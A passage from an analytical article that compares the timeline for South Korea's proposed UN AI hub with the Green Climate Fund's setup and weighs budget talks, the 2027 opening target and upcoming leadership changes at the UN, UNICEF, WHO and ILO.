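| Selection of the host | 20 October 2012 | 0 | No formal decision by the organisations |
| Draft agreement before the board | 15 March 2013 | 5 | No published draft |
| Signing complete | 10 June 2013 | 8 | Not reached |
| Entry into force | 27 August 2013 | 10 | Not reached |
| Opening | 4 December 2013 | 13½ | Government aims for 2027 |

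South Korea's offer to host the Green Climate Fund included $40 million from 2014 to 2017 for a trust fund to help developing countries deal with climate change. The Korea Times (2012) reported that it also promised $7 million towards running costs up to 2019. Incheon offered 15 floors of a new tower free of charge, according to The AsiaN's *Songdo leads fight against climate change*. At late 2026 exchange rates, the $47 million in cash would be about 70 billion won, or roughly 10 billion won a year over seven years. A similar sum for the hub would fit easily into the science ministry's budget for an "AI inclusive society". However, the Green Climate Fund needed offices but no large computing centre.

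Reklev and Yoo (2013) reported for Reuters that the launch of the Green Climate Fund was "largely symbolic" because the fund was unlikely to be fully operational until the second half of 2014. Rich countries had not paid on schedule, so the fund had only the $40 million that South Korea had promised, which also had to cover administration. It made its first investment decisions in 2015, according to Incheon Metropolitan City's *About the GCF*. If the hub's launch is similarly symbolic, it may take a year or more to produce a tool that anyone uses.

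### The talks since May and the 2027 target

Officials told Asia Business Daily in late May that the government aims to open the hub in 2027 and that the task force was making its final preparations. They were in talks with the UN on staff numbers and the Korean share, and were also discussing whether to include the hub's costs in the 2027 budget. A senior UN official had reportedly told Cha's team that, in the official's experience, the UN had never united and signed so quickly, but none of the signed texts was binding.

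Since then, neither side appears to have announced a staff number, a Korean share or a division of costs. The discussion about costs led to the hub's inclusion in the science ministry's budget, though no amount has been published. UNICEF has not reported that the legal and governance foundations it discussed with Kim Min-seok in April are complete.

At the Green Climate Fund's pace, the hub would have needed formal selection by mid-November 2026 to open by the end of 2027. If the organisations accept South Korea's terms in February 2027, when Incheon expects the city to be chosen, the hub would open around the start of April 2028 at the same pace. A separate National Assembly vote on a new treaty could add more time. The Assembly ratified GGGI's headquarters agreement five months after it was signed, while the fund's agreement took effect in less than three months.

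The process may be faster this time, partly because the nine organisations already exist in law, while the Green Climate Fund was still acquiring its legal capacity and recruiting its first executive director. Korean officials can also negotiate before they choose a city. The UNCITRAL agreement took effect 29 days after it was signed, probably because it relied on a convention already in force in South Korea.

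But even that small centre took a long time to arrange. In December 2009 the General Assembly noted a request from UNCITRAL to explore a regional presence, and the UN consulted widely among its member states before it accepted South Korea's offer. The agreement took effect almost 26 months after the Assembly's resolution. South Korea now has to satisfy nine organisations and five banks, whereas the Green Climate Fund had a single board that could choose a host and approve the text of an agreement.

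A temporary office with staff from a few agencies is quite possible in 2027, especially if they can extend their existing arrangements in South Korea. A campus with all nine organisations, a shared computing platform and agreed rules for sensitive data is unlikely before 2028. If the government announces a launch next year, the number of agency staff working at the hub and the agreements in force will be better measures of progress than the launch itself.

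### The change of Secretary-General

Guterres's successor takes office on 1 January 2027 and could affect the hub most directly through the UN's legal office, which advises on host agreements and on the use of the UN's name and emblem. The new Secretary-General will also decide how firmly to pursue the savings and mergers that Guterres began, and that decision could help or hurt the hub.

New appointments could also affect agencies' support for the hub. Catherine Russell, who committed UNICEF to the project, is due to complete her five-year term in early 2027, and the Secretary-General appoints the agency's head after consulting its board. Leadership changes at some of the other bodies would put fewer personal promises to South Korea at risk. UNEP, UNHCR, UNICEF and the WFP sent deputies or other senior officials to the May ceremony, not their heads, according to the photograph caption in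 박's article on the site search.

The terms of two specialised agency heads, who are elected by their own agencies, also end in 2027. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus must leave the WHO in August, and Gilbert Houngbo's current term at the ILO ends in September. Both have supported the hub since the talks in Geneva. If South Korea has not secured binding terms with both agencies by then, it may have to make its case again to a new head of the WHO and possibly of the ILO.
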